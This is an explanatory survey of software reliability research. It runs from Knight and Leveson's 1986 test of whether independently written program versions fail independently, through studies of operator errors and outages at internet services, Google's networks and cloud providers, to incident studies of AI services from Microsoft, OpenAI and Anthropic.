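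Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 tests, so that the tests would not filter out common mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs.

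The individual programs were quite reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed on the same input about 127 times. The actual number was 1,255, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Voting still reduced failures, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three versions and 0.0007 for single versions, which makes the groups about 18 times better. If failures were independent, two typical versions would fail together with probability 0.0007², or on about one in two million inputs. A group of three contains three such pairs, so its failure rate would be about 0.0000015, nearly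 500 times better than a single version's.

Why did programmers who never spoke to each other fail on the same inputs? Eckhardt and Lee had offered an explanation in 1985, which *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarises: some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that two versions both fail is:

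average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on 10% of those and never on the others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together on one input in a million, but the true rate is one in 10,000.

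Knight and Leveson found that programs could fail on the same input even when their programmers had made seemingly unrelated mistakes, sometimes in different parts of the code. Sharing code makes joint failures more likely. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* describes two checks on a satellite catalogue that used the same set of constants, so they could never disagree about the meaning of a status code.

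### The dispute over the experiment

Avižienis and several of his former students at UCLA argued that better working methods would have prevented most of the shared faults. They criticised the casual programming by the students in the experiment and the small number of acceptance tests. They also pointed to their own six-version experiment, in which only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 removed before acceptance.

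Knight and Leveson replied that this was the wrong thing to count, because different faults can cause programs to fail together. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence. Their students' programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates, although some of those experiments may have used unusually hard inputs. One participant had more than ten years of professional experience, but that person's program had failures that correlated with those in the program of a student with none.

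They also questioned how diverse the UCLA versions were. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and data structures, whereas their own was six pages long and left those choices to the programmer.

A separate NASA experiment, which used 20 programs from four universities and a method close to UCLA's, supports their main conclusion that versions do not fail independently. Single versions failed at a rate of 0.006 and groups of three at 0.0002. By the rough calculation above, independent failures would have given groups a rate of about 0.0001, so shared failures only about doubled it. In Knight and Leveson's data, shared failures raised the rate nearly 30-fold. Their effect evidently varies a great deal, and *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* reports that a later study by Lyu and colleagues even claimed that versions did fail independently.

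Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They found 429 shared failures, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. But one program failed 10,469 times per million inputs while the other 47 averaged only about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that one program. Many of the others confused two ways of drawing a circle around three points, a mistake that voting cannot correct when most of the group shares it.

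Knight and Leveson limited their result to the problem they had studied. They objected mainly to relying on N-version programming where lives were at stake, and did not reject the method altogether. US aviation regulators, for example, expected critical systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently at that level of reliability.

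### Diverse versions need repair

Gray and Siewiorek pointed out that diverse versions need repair after they fail. Suppose three versions vote, each fails once a year on average, and a failed version is not repaired. The first failure comes after four months on average. The second comes an average of six months later and removes the majority. The group lasts only ten months on average, compared with a year for a single version, even though the failures are independent.

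If repair takes four hours, the same group lasts about 365 years on average, because the second failure must occur during one of those short repairs. For software, repair includes restoring the failed version's internal data, so restarting the program may not be enough if it was tracking an aircraft's position or a customer's account.

When a version failed, the UCLA team's recovery scheme gave it data from the others. This works only if all versions keep the same internal variables at the points where they exchange data. One version had extra variables that the scheme could not check or correct, so the team banned them. Knight and Leveson objected that such restrictions, together with the detailed specification, had left the versions with practically identical designs.

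## Internet services and Google's networks: failures during operation and change

Even when different people write the programs, the same operators usually configure them, so one wrong command can stop them all. Tandem's records are weak evidence of how often this happens because they depended on customers' reports. Two later studies used records that operators kept for their own work.

### Three internet services

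In 2003 David Oppenheimer, Archana Ganapathi and David Patterson of the University of California, Berkeley, published *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* Three companies let them read internal problem reports on condition of anonymity. They called the services Online, a portal with e-mail and newsgroups; Content, which hosted files for customers; and ReadMostly, a busy site whose users read a lot of data but changed very little.

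*Architecture and Dependability of Large-Scale Internet Services* (Oppenheimer and Patterson, 2002) describes three services, Online, Content and ReadMostly, that all ran custom software on large numbers of cheap computers but had different amounts of redundancy. Online had about 500 machines at two sites. Each of its storage servers held the data of some 65,000 users, who lost access if it failed. Content also had about 500 machines, and kept a second copy of every file at a twin site. ReadMostly had more than 2,000 machines and copied its data both within and between sites.

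The researchers treated operators as components of the system, like discs and programs. They counted a component failure when any component did not behave as expected, and a service failure when this cut users off from part of the service or slowed it badly. Online had 296 component failures in seven months, which led to 40 service failures, and Content had 205 in three months, which led to 56. Service failures from five more months at Online and six months at ReadMostly brought the total to 138.

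The Internet service Content had about 19 service failures a month, whereas a Tandem system went years between outages. However, many of Content's failures affected only some users, and the services changed their software every few days or weeks.

Operator errors were the leading cause at Online and Content, with software second, much as in Gray's first table. Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues (2004), in *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services*, put the operators' share at 19% to 36% across the three services. Oppenheimer and Patterson had earlier published a breakdown for two of them:

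| Cause of service failure | Content, one month (20 failures) | ReadMostly, six months (21 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 50% | 19% |
| Software on the computers | 25% | 5% |
| Hardware of the computers | 0% | 0% |
| Network hardware | 0% | 10% |
| Network software | 0% | 19% |
| Network, cause unknown | 15% | 33% |
| Not listed | 10% | 14% |

The 50% share attributed to operators at Content came from a single month. Over three months their share there was at most 36%, which shows how unstable estimates from such small samples are. Even in the full study, chance could explain why the operators' share was larger than software's at either service.

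At all three services, more than half of the operator errors behind service failures were configuration mistakes, and at one service nearly all were. Most of the errors happened during routine work, such as replacing machines or upgrading software, rather than while someone was dealing with another fault, the situation that had worried Bartlett.

### Why spares did not stop operator errors

Operators did not fail more often than machines or programs, but their errors got past the spares more often. Oppenheimer and Patterson counted both kinds of failure for one month at Content:

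| Component that failed | Component failures | Service failures that resulted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator working on a computer | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Software on a computer | 41 | 5 | 12% |
| Hardware of a computer | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Network, cause unknown | 27 | 3 | 11% |

If the spares had masked operator errors as often as they masked software failures, the 18 operator errors would have caused about two service failures instead of nine.

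Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson attributed the difference to what operators work on. When a disc breaks, other machines with working discs can take over. Operators usually edit configuration or content files that all or much of the service uses, so a mistake affects every machine that reads the file and leaves no healthy spare to take over.

An operator can also disable several spares in turn. At Online, someone accidentally shut down three of the six servers for one group of users by giving each the same command. Nobody could switch them back on remotely, so a staff member had to travel to the site, and some functions ran at half their normal performance for 37 minutes. A second way of controlling the servers would have helped where more copies of the data would not.

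Part of the gap between 50% for operators and 12% for software may arise because operators don't record all their harmless errors. Monitoring tools detect a crashed program even if no user notices, but an operator who mistypes a command and corrects it a minute later has little reason to file a report. Still, Content's operators would have had to leave about 56 harmless errors unrecorded that month, three for every one they recorded, to bring their rate down to software's.

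Network failures also caused outages that spare equipment did not prevent. At ReadMostly, they made up 76% of service failures, including three of the four that operators caused. Services seldom had spare network equipment within a site, and two supposedly separate lines out of a building often shared a cable a short distance away. When networks fail, they also tend to slow down or drop some data instead of stopping cleanly, so they lack the fail-fast behaviour that takeover by a spare depends on.

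ReadMostly's staff made fewer day-to-day changes than those at Online and Content, which may explain why operators caused so few of its failures. But ReadMostly also had simpler, better-tested software and more spare machines, so its record doesn't show how much making fewer changes helped.

### Repair times and countermeasures

Operator errors often took significantly longer to repair than other failures. At the two services where they were the leading cause, they also contributed the most repair time, according to Nagaraja and colleagues. One likely reason is that a restart clears many software failures but leaves a wrong setting in place, which someone then has to find. The measured times exclude the period before anyone noticed the problem, and they depend on how urgent the operators thought it was.

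Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson examined 40 of Online's service failures to judge which countermeasures could have prevented each one or reduced its effects. Testing the live service would have helped in 26 cases, better detection and reporting of failures in more than ten, and additional redundancy in nine. Tools that check configuration files for mistakes also looked promising.

Live testing here means checks such as posting a news article and seeing whether it appears. At Online, some articles did not appear because an operator had configured a mail server without a program that looked up users' names. The operator did not realise that the server needed this program to confirm who had sent each article. The server silently discarded the articles it could not verify.

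Tests before release can miss faults that arise only when programs interact. One upgrade to Online's e-mail software changed the format of its requests to a database. The requests failed, the software kept repeating them, and the resulting overload stopped every service that used the database. Testing had missed the fault because the new software was tested separately from the unchanged database.

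These counts are judgements made in hindsight, and Online already used several of the techniques to some extent. Live tests are also expensive because programmers have to rewrite them whenever the service changes. The researchers thought redundancy and better monitoring gave the most benefit for their cost, although live testing would have helped in more cases.

### Google's failures during planned work

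*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analysed 103 post-mortem reports on large failures in Google's networks over two years. Google's staff write a post-mortem after each new kind of large failure and confirm the causes by reproducing at least part of the failure. The process avoids blame, which should make people more willing to admit mistakes.

The reports cover the networks inside Google's data centres and two long-distance networks, one for users' traffic and one for traffic between data centres. About 80% of the failures lasted between 10 and 100 minutes, although Google's target for its most important traffic was no more than a few minutes of downtime a month. More than 30 of the failures cut off all traffic to or from some part of the network, often a whole cluster of servers.

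No single cause dominated. Govindan and colleagues sorted the causes into 19 categories, and the largest covered only 13 failures:

| Part of the network | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment that carries the traffic | 6 | Several devices failing at once, devices running out of memory |
| Software that chooses the routes | 7 | Bad data passing from one program to the next, a faulty update sent to many devices |
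| Work on the network | 6 | Misjudged risk, wrong instructions, a mistaken command, a bug in an automated script |

Nearly 70 of the 103 failures began while staff or their scripts were carrying out a planned operation on the part of the network that failed. These operations included upgrading a router, replacing a component or installing new control software (the programs that configure and update the machines doing the work and direct traffic among them). Software bugs contributed to nearly 35 failures, including some that began during planned operations.

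Coincidence probably explains few of these cases, because Govindan and colleagues looked for work on the failed element itself, not just anywhere in the network. Google scheduled 58 such operations in a typical week, or about 3,000 a year, so most must have gone well. However, these figures cannot give a failure rate, because the reports leave out repeated failures and the count of 58 excludes some automated operations.

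Leaving out repeated failures may also inflate the role of change. Ten hardware failures of the same kind would appear once, whereas changes keep producing new kinds of failure. The two-thirds figure is therefore a share of the kinds of large failure, and the share of all outages could be lower.

### A router taken down for new cables

One incident began with routine electrical work. A large router on the network between data centres had three copies of the software that controlled its switches. The copies communicated over a separate small network, which had spare routers of its own. The failure went as follows:

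1. Staff took one of the small network's routers out of service to replace its power cables.
2. Another router was meant to take over automatically, but the takeover was set to begin only after a delay.
3. The copies of the control software had a shorter time limit for hearing from each other. It ran out first, and two copies each concluded that the other had gone and took charge.
4. The switches could still reach both copies, so they had two controllers at once. Engineers call this a split brain.
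5. A monitoring script detected the conflict and left one copy in charge.
6. Because of a bug, that copy had an inconsistent record of the network's state, and it gave the switches wrong instructions. The large router stopped delivering traffic.
7. Data centres that had used it switched to Google's other long-distance network, which did not have enough capacity and began to drop data.

Nearly every step in this account had a spare, and most of the damage came from the way the spares took over. Nobody typed a wrong command. Tandem's processors also treated a lack of messages as a sign of failure, but their second bus let them keep communicating if the first failed. At Google, a longer time limit in step 3 would have prevented the split brain, and correct software in step 6 would have made it harmless.

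### Rules for changing a running network

Govindan and colleagues drew a set of design rules from the reports. Several limit how much a single mistake can reach:

- Engineers should divide a large router into parts, each with its own control software, so that a failure disables only one part.
- A change that affects many devices needs two lists, one of the devices to take out of service and one of those to leave alone. The software rejects the change if the lists conflict. Google adopted this rule after a misconfigured wildcard took hundreds of devices out of service instead of two.
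- New software should go out in a staged rollout, meaning to a few machines first and to the rest only if those stay healthy. Google might start with 0.1% of the switches in the racks of one small cluster, and watch them for several days before going further.
- Each new feature needs a "big red button" with which operators can return at once to the older method.

Another rule is for the network to "fail open", meaning that the switches keep using their last good instructions if the control software stops. Tandem's fail-fast principle suits data such as bank balances, where an error does harm at once, but a network route that was right a minute ago is probably still right. The old instructions become dangerous as cables and devices fail, so failing open works only if staff restore the control software before that happens.

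Google also decided to change its network more often, and tried to put new features and configuration into use every week. Govindan and colleagues rejected the idea of leaving a working system alone, which Gray had leaned towards and which the finding about planned work might seem to support. They argued that a growing network needs new capacity and features, and that people and software handle rare events badly. Small changes are easier to check than a year's worth at once, and frequent changes force operators to automate the checking.

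A team that moves from yearly to weekly releases makes 52 times as many changes, so total harm falls only if the expected harm from each change falls by more than a factor of 52. Splitting the new code into smaller pieces achieves much of this reduction for bugs in the code. It does not reduce the risks of the installation itself, such as a wrong command, which have to be reduced through automation and practice. Govindan and colleagues reported that availability had improved while the network grew many times larger, but gave no figures. Google also adopted several rules together, so nobody can tell how much the frequent changes contributed.

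### Is "operator error" a cause?

Some researchers who study accidents reject "operator error" as an explanation. Cook argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that a serious accident requires several faults, none of which would cause it alone, and that naming one as the root cause is "fundamentally wrong". Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was at the time. In Cook's view, organisations leave the conflict between production and safety unresolved until an operator has to act, and afterwards they call the operator's choice an error.

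*Behind Human Error*, by Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, also drew attention to latent failures, weaknesses that can exist in a system without causing an accident. *Complex Systems Failure*, a part of the book's second edition, goes further and argues that what people label human error is never the cause.

The label can also delay a remedy. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* gives an example from the engineer Nancy Leveson. About 16,000 American railway workers died while coupling trains in seven years of the late nineteenth century. Managers blamed the deaths on the workers' mistakes, but coupling by hand was eventually outlawed.

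One service the Berkeley researchers studied kept its problem reports in a database, with a copy on a second machine. Tape backups had not worked for a year and a half, and staff had given the repair a low priority because the second copy existed. One night the disc with the original failed. Later that night an operator, unaware of the failure, wiped the second machine and reinstalled its software, destroying the last copy.

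Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson counted both the neglected backup and the wiping as operator errors, though "arguably understandable ones". A day earlier, the same command would have destroyed only a spare copy, and perhaps nobody would have called it an error. Having a spare had also hidden the first failure from the person who most needed to know about it.

The objection that investigators blame the last person to act applies to Gray's figures, because he assigned each failure to the last component in the chain. The Berkeley researchers chose the first component to fail, but this made little difference to their totals because almost all their chains had only one or two links. Neither method counts conditions such as a confusing tool or a missing warning, because these are not components that fail.

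Cook's point about root causes is less damaging to the Google study. Govindan and colleagues defined a root cause as something without which the failure would not have happened, and they allowed a failure to have several. This definition is compatible with Cook's view that only a combination of faults is sufficient to cause a failure, but it also means that a table of causes does not show how to divide up the blame.

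In the Google sample, mistakes in carrying out an operation formed one of the 19 categories, so they account for at most 13 of the 103 failures. Counting only these mistakes would make people look like a minor cause, but nearly 70 failures, about two-thirds of the sample, happened during planned work. The count of failures during planned work is more reliable because it depends on when a failure happened, not on whether someone should have known better.

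The remedies in both studies also address the objection, because they mostly change the tools. The Berkeley researchers wanted designers to treat operators as "first-class users" and give them software that shows how the parts of a service depend on each other and warns of a bad setting before it takes effect. Google's rule about two lists is based on the assumption that people will go on making mistakes, and it stops some of them from spreading.

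Nagaraja and colleagues tested this approach with 21 volunteers, from students to professional administrators, who ran a small auction website. In 43 sessions the volunteers made 42 mistakes, 24 of them in configuration. Twelve of the 14 people who tried to add a server made mistakes, including at least one of the two experts. Five unnecessarily shut down both web servers at once, which stopped the whole site. Because nearly everyone made mistakes when adding a server, it makes more sense to improve that task than to try to improve the people doing it.

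The team then built a system that hid a changed component from users, sent it copies of real requests, and compared its answers with those expected. The system would have caught 28 of the 42 mistakes. This result comes from one small website and from mistakes the designers had already studied, so a commercial service might benefit less.

Cook doubted remedies of this kind. He argued that an identical accident is very unlikely to recur and that new safeguards make a system more complex. Several of the volunteers independently made the same mistakes, which is evidence against the first claim. Google's experience partly supports the second. Its engineers wrote scripts to replace long sequences of manual commands, and these improved availability overall. But one script was out of date after a change in how the network grouped its links. During an upgrade, it reconnected the links in the wrong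 order and cut a cluster off from both long-distance networks.

Govindan and colleagues recorded the failure as an automation bug because a script carried out those steps, but it would probably have counted as human error if an operator had typed them by hand. The spread of such scripts may partly explain why later counts of cloud outages report less human error.

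## 597 cloud outages from 2009 to 2015, and newer counts

In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) counted the causes of cloud outages and found human error near the bottom of the list. They studied 32 popular services, including Gmail, Facebook, Netflix and Amazon's cloud. They searched the web for outages of each service in each month from 2009 to 2015 and read the first 30 results of each search. This gave them 1,247 news stories and post-mortem reports, which described 597 unplanned outages.

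An outage counted if it was publicly reported and made at least one essential function, such as logging in, unavailable to all users or a significant number of them. Losing a minor function, such as changing a profile picture, did not count.

The reports gave no cause for 355 of the outages. The researchers gave each of the other 242 one or more cause labels, 340 in all:

| Cause | Outages | Share of the 340 labels | Share of the 242 outages with a known cause |
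|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrades | 54 | 16% | 22% |
| Network | 52 | 15% | 21% |
| Bugs | 51 | 15% | 21% |
| Configuration | 34 | 10% | 14% |
| Load | 31 | 9% | 13% |
| Failure of another service | 28 | 8% | 12% |
| Power | 21 | 6% | 9% |
| Security attacks | 17 | 5% | 7% |
| Human error | 14 | 4% | 6% |
| Storage | 13 | 4% | 5% |
| Servers | 11 | 3% | 5% |
| Natural disasters and other external events | 9 | 3% | 4% |
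| Other hardware | 5 | 1% | 2% |

The study prints only the first set of percentages, which are shares of cause labels, though it often describes them as shares of outages. An outage could have several labels. In 2014, for example, an operator at Microsoft's Azure cloud made a mistaken configuration change during an upgrade, which exposed a bug, so that outage counts under four causes. Upgrades account for 16% of the labels but played a part in 22% of the outages with a known cause.

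Upgrades here include new hardware and software updates. Many of the software updates had passed their tests and failed only when they interacted with other software in the live service, as Online's e-mail upgrade did.

Because 355 of the 597 outages are unexplained, the share due to each cause is very uncertain. Upgrades would account for 9% of all outages if they caused none of the unexplained ones, and 69% if they caused all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but the top three causes are only three outages apart, so their order means very little.

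### Where the human errors went

The researchers labeled an outage as human error only when a report clearly said a person had made a mistake. If a company blamed "a configuration problem", the researchers recorded only configuration as the cause, since either an operator or a bug could have produced the wrong setting. The Berkeley researchers, who had access to internal records, counted an operator's wrong setting as an operator error.

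A broader count, of outages labeled as human error, configuration or both, gives 39, or 16% of those with a known cause. Nine of these had both labels. Adding upgrades raises the total to between 81 and 86, about a third. That is close to the top of the 19% to 36% range for operators at the three internet services, but an update that fails because of a bug is not really an operator's mistake.

Gunawi and colleagues found the low figure for human error partly encouraging, but they also saw mistakes moving into automation. At Dropbox in January 2014, a faulty upgrade script reinstalled the software on machines holding live data. Google's script that reconnected links in the wrong order was a similar case.

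### Detection, takeover and backup

These services stopped even though they had plenty of spare machines. Gunawi and colleagues argued that a spare helps only if the system detects the failure, the takeover succeeds, and the backup works.

Even if each step in this chain works 99% of the time, independently of the others, all three work only about 97% of the time. About three in every hundred faults would get past the spares.

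**Detection.** In January 2014, a software bug at Google generated a corrupt configuration and sent it to live services. The system did not detect that the configuration was corrupt, and the services could no longer handle their normal load. Spare machines did not help because nothing triggered a switch to them.

In August 2011 a transformer failed at the utility that powered Amazon's data centres in Europe. Backup generators were available, but a controller failed to synchronise them, so they could not take over properly.

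**Backup.** In October 2012 a server in Amazon's storage system failed, and several other servers kept trying unsuccessfully to contact it. The same bug made each of them leak memory, gradually using it up without releasing it. A second bug, in the monitoring software, hid the leak until it was too late to prevent an outage.

The Amazon case shows a limit to Gray's argument about transient faults. A Tandem backup often survived a bug because its processor was in a different state from the primary's. At Amazon, the failed server put all the others in the same state and kept them there.

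Backups can also fail by coincidence. One service kept three copies of its data and needed two of them to accept a change. A cut fibre cable and an unrelated storage fault made two copies unreachable at the same time. Gunawi and colleagues also found double failures of power supplies, network switches and servers, some of which may have had a shared cause missing from the public reports.

### When recovery creates overload

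A takeover can work as designed and still make things worse. Gunawi and colleagues called this a recovery storm: the attempt to recover creates extra work, which overloads the service and triggers more recovery. An outage at Facebook in September 2010 developed like this:

1. Someone changed a configuration setting on the servers.
2. All the machines that used the setting wrongly judged the new value to be invalid.
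3. Each machine tried to repair the problem by asking a group of databases for the value again.
4. The flood of requests overwhelmed the databases.
5. The machines did not get a usable answer, so they kept asking.

Retrying is sensible for one machine, and Tandem's process pairs survived most transient faults that way, but thousands of machines retrying at once can prolong the fault.

Copying data can have the same effect. In April 2011, many of Amazon's storage machines lost contact with their second copies and began looking for space to make new ones. There was not enough, so they kept searching, which added to the load.

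Overload can also spread through healthy machines. Suppose ten servers each run at 85% of capacity and two fail. The other eight would need to run at 106%. If that makes one more fail, the remaining seven would need to run at 121%, and they soon fail too. If the ten servers had been running at 60%, losing two would raise the load on the others only to 75%. Spare capacity therefore has to cover the work of the failed machines plus any extra work that recovery creates.

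The chain explains individual outages well, but Gunawi and colleagues did not count how often each step failed. They also could not learn from news reports how often all three steps worked, because successful takeovers go unreported. Tandem's records suggest that spares masked nearly all hardware faults, and spares may do the same in cloud services that still have several outages a year.

### The physical third

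Network, power, storage, server, hardware and disaster labels add up to 111 of the 340, or 33%. Upgrades, bugs, configuration and human error make up 45%, and load, attacks and failures of other services make up the remaining 22%. A third is a lot for the kinds of failure that spare parts are supposed to cover.

Some of the 111 labels did not really describe physical failures. The network label appeared with the upgrade label 13 times, the configuration label seven times and the bug label five times. Removing those 25 leaves 86 labels, a quarter of the total. The storage label also covers databases and file systems, so a few more may belong with software.

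In Gray's first table, hardware and the environment together caused 32% of Tandem's outages in 1985, almost the same proportion. The categories are too different to read much into the match, but these counts do not suggest that physical causes had become negligible by 2015.

Physical failures also tended to last longer. The median outage lasted between 1.5 and 24 hours depending on the cause, and was longest for natural disasters and power failures. Gunawi and colleagues attribute this to such events often disabling the backups too. Ranking the causes by hours lost would therefore move physical failures up the list. Natural disasters similarly stood out by duration in the GAO's telephone data.

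### Which outages become news

A short outage at a small service seldom makes the news. Popular services get more coverage, and some companies are more open about their outages than others, so a company that said nothing would look more reliable. One social network averaged 23 reported outages a year, mostly because the company announced them in its own press releases.

The public record probably distorts the causes too. Journalists can see a lightning strike or a surge of users on New Year's Eve, but they depend on the company to learn about a wrong setting. Companies also tend to write detailed post-mortems for large, complicated outages, which are most likely to involve several causes and a backup that failed to take over.

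The services were less available than the study's figures suggest, because some outages are missing from its data. Even by those figures, 25 of the 32 services averaged less than 99.9% availability (more than 8.8 hours of downtime a year), and two averaged less than 99%.

### Providers' own incident reports

Cloud companies now publish many incident reports on their status pages, which should reduce the dependence on journalists, but the reports often leave out the cause. Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, collected 3,087 reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google published between 2016 and 2024. Only Microsoft's 127 reports, 4% of the total, gave detailed causes.

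They also tested whether AI models could classify the reports. On a sample of 95 Microsoft reports, the best of six models chose the same cause category as the human readers 74% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but no model can identify a cause that the company left out of its report.

The *Cloud Uptime Archive* includes a manual analysis of Microsoft's and Google's cloud outages in 2020. The companies gave no cause for 122 of about 267 events. The analysis excludes Amazon because it named a cause for only 2.1% of its events.

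Configuration errors were the most common known cause of outages, by the widest margin in outages that affected more than one region (a region is a group of data centres in one part of the world). Outages within a single region had a more even mix of causes, including overload, failed machines, network errors and side effects of maintenance.

That pattern makes sense because a fire or a broken machine in one region does not usually affect another, while the same wrong setting can reach several regions within minutes. But the evidence comes from one year and two companies, and nearly half of the events had no stated cause.

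*CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a newer test set for tools that diagnose outages, covers more companies. It contains 950 incident reports with 911 root causes. The reports come from Atlassian (429), Google Cloud (176), GitHub (144), Azure (120) and Google Workspace (81). Atlassian, which makes software for workplace teams, supplied 45% of them, so each cause's share of the total would largely reflect one company's outages. The high proportion of reports with a cause also suggests that the compilers favoured well-explained incidents. The set is therefore better suited to testing tools than to estimating how common each cause is.

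### What data centre operators say

Power's share was 45% in the survey by Donnellan and colleagues but 9% among the cloud outages with a known cause in Gunawi's study. Most of the gap probably exists because the survey covered outages at the operators' own sites. A cloud service running in several buildings may lose power in one without its users noticing, so the same power failure could appear in the survey but not in the news.

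In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 23% of 403 respondents named networks as the most common cause of interruptions to IT services over the previous three years, 21% named power, and just under a fifth named IT systems and software. About a fifth reported no such interruptions.

Physical and software causes overlap in these answers. Among 122 respondents who had experienced a major network outage, 41% listed configuration or change management as a common cause. Each respondent could choose up to three causes, so the 41% is a share of respondents, not of outages.

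Software problems were cited more often for outages at outside providers, such as cloud companies. Of 59 respondents who had suffered a major outage caused by an outside provider, 54% named software or configuration errors as a common cause. These respondents were customers, so they had to rely largely on what the provider told them.

Donnellan and colleagues also saw a shift from operators' mistakes towards faults in the software itself. For IT system outages, 53% of respondents named software or firmware faults and 51% named configuration and change management. There were only 74 respondents, so the difference is about one person and isn't evidence of a shift. The change from earlier years, when configuration led, may still be real.

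The survey is more useful for the overall trend. The share of operators who had an outage with some impact in the previous three years fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025. Power may therefore still cause the largest share of outages even as the total shrinks. Of 98 operators, 87% said that better management, processes or configuration would have prevented their latest outage, though this is easy to say in hindsight.

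Uptime separately collected 122 publicly reported outages in 2025. Of ten it listed among the most severe, four came from software or configuration, three from ransomware (attacks that lock a victim's data and demand payment), two from fires and one from a cooling failure during maintenance. Three of the four software or configuration outages were at Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare. One of the fires permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of South Korean government data, which suggests much of it had no usable copy elsewhere.

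### Microsoft's AI services

The most detailed recent figures on causes come from inside Microsoft. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined serious incidents in its generative AI services, which produce text or images on request, from June 2020 to February 2024. They included only incidents with a detailed analysis of the cause:

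| Cause | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Worn-out processors, network faults, corrupted storage |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Wrong settings, updates that conflict with each other |
| Code | 21.5% | Missing checks on data, badly handled errors |
| Customers' use of the service | 14.1% | A badly formed query that overloaded a processor |
| Operation errors | 12.7% | Expired credentials, outdated software components |

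Infrastructure is the largest category, but configuration, code and operation errors together make up 59% of incidents. The share due to people again depends on how incidents are categorized. Just over half of the configuration incidents were wrong settings, which the researchers said were typically human mistakes. Adding these to operation errors doubles the human share to about 26%. Microsoft did not allow the researchers to publish the number of incidents, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error.

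In 14.5% of the incidents in this study, there was no outage, but the service gave bad output. Faulty graphics processors, for example, sometimes returned gibberish instead of stopping. Tandem's fail-fast design was meant to prevent this kind of failure.

In the study's larger sample, which included minor incidents, people noticed 38.3% of the AI services' incidents before the monitoring software did, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Automatic takeover cannot begin while a failure remains undetected. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may narrow as they mature.

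Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, the program that runs a model to produce answers. About 20% came from infrastructure, and the rest came from model configuration and operations.

Ranganathan and colleagues put misconfigured deployment templates under infrastructure and faulty rollouts under operations, so their counts don't show that configuration problems had nearly disappeared since the earlier study. Timeouts made up about 40% of their engine category, but a timeout is often a symptom of another problem, such as overload or a bug. When an incident had several causes, they chose the one that its summary mentioned first. The two studies, both from the same company, have different leading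 causes, but much of the difference may come from how incidents were classified.

About 96% of the 156 incidents affected only one endpoint, the address through which customers reach a particular model. The researchers took this as a sign that failures were well contained. However, Microsoft grades incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4, and the sample contains only grades 2 and 2.5. It therefore excludes any grade 0 or 1 incidents, which are the ones most likely to have spread.

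### Outages of public AI services

Outside researchers know much less about why public AI services fail. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected the status reports of eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. Only 6.15% of the incident reports came with a post-mortem, too few to rank the causes.

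The availability figures from the status pages depend heavily on how downtime is defined. ChatGPT had 70 outages in about 19 months, 42 of which affected only some users. OpenAI counts each minute of a partial outage as 0.3 minutes, which gives an average availability of 99.66%. Counting every minute in full nearly doubles the downtime and lowers availability to about 99.36%. The conventional computer Gray described in 1985 was available about 99.6% of the time, but its failures affected all users.

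More recent figures rely on problem reports from users. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, Ookla analysed 3.7 million reports from American users between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. It counted a day as a disruption if a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Four major AI apps had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's Claude had 39 of the 51.

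Such a large rise probably means that reliability got worse, but how much worse is uncertain. If Ookla calculated one median for the whole period, user growth alone would push more of the later days over the threshold. The complaints do not show the causes either.

The earlier status reports are better evidence of whether services fail together. When one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the others had one on the same day more than 80% of the time. Nearly 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three services, while about 58% of OpenAI's affected only one of its four. Chu and colleagues attributed the difference to weaker isolation between Anthropic's services, which presumably shared more of their underlying systems.

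They found no correlation between different companies' services and suggested that users could keep one as a backup for another, but their own counts leave some doubt. Claude had an outage on 29 days, and ChatGPT had one on seven of those. ChatGPT had outages on about 11% of all days, so if the two failed independently, they would share only about three outage days. The excess could be due to chance, or to both companies' services failing more often on weekdays. Even so, Claude's outages overlapped far less with ChatGPT's than with those of Anthropic's own programming interface, which had an outage on 24 of the 29 days.

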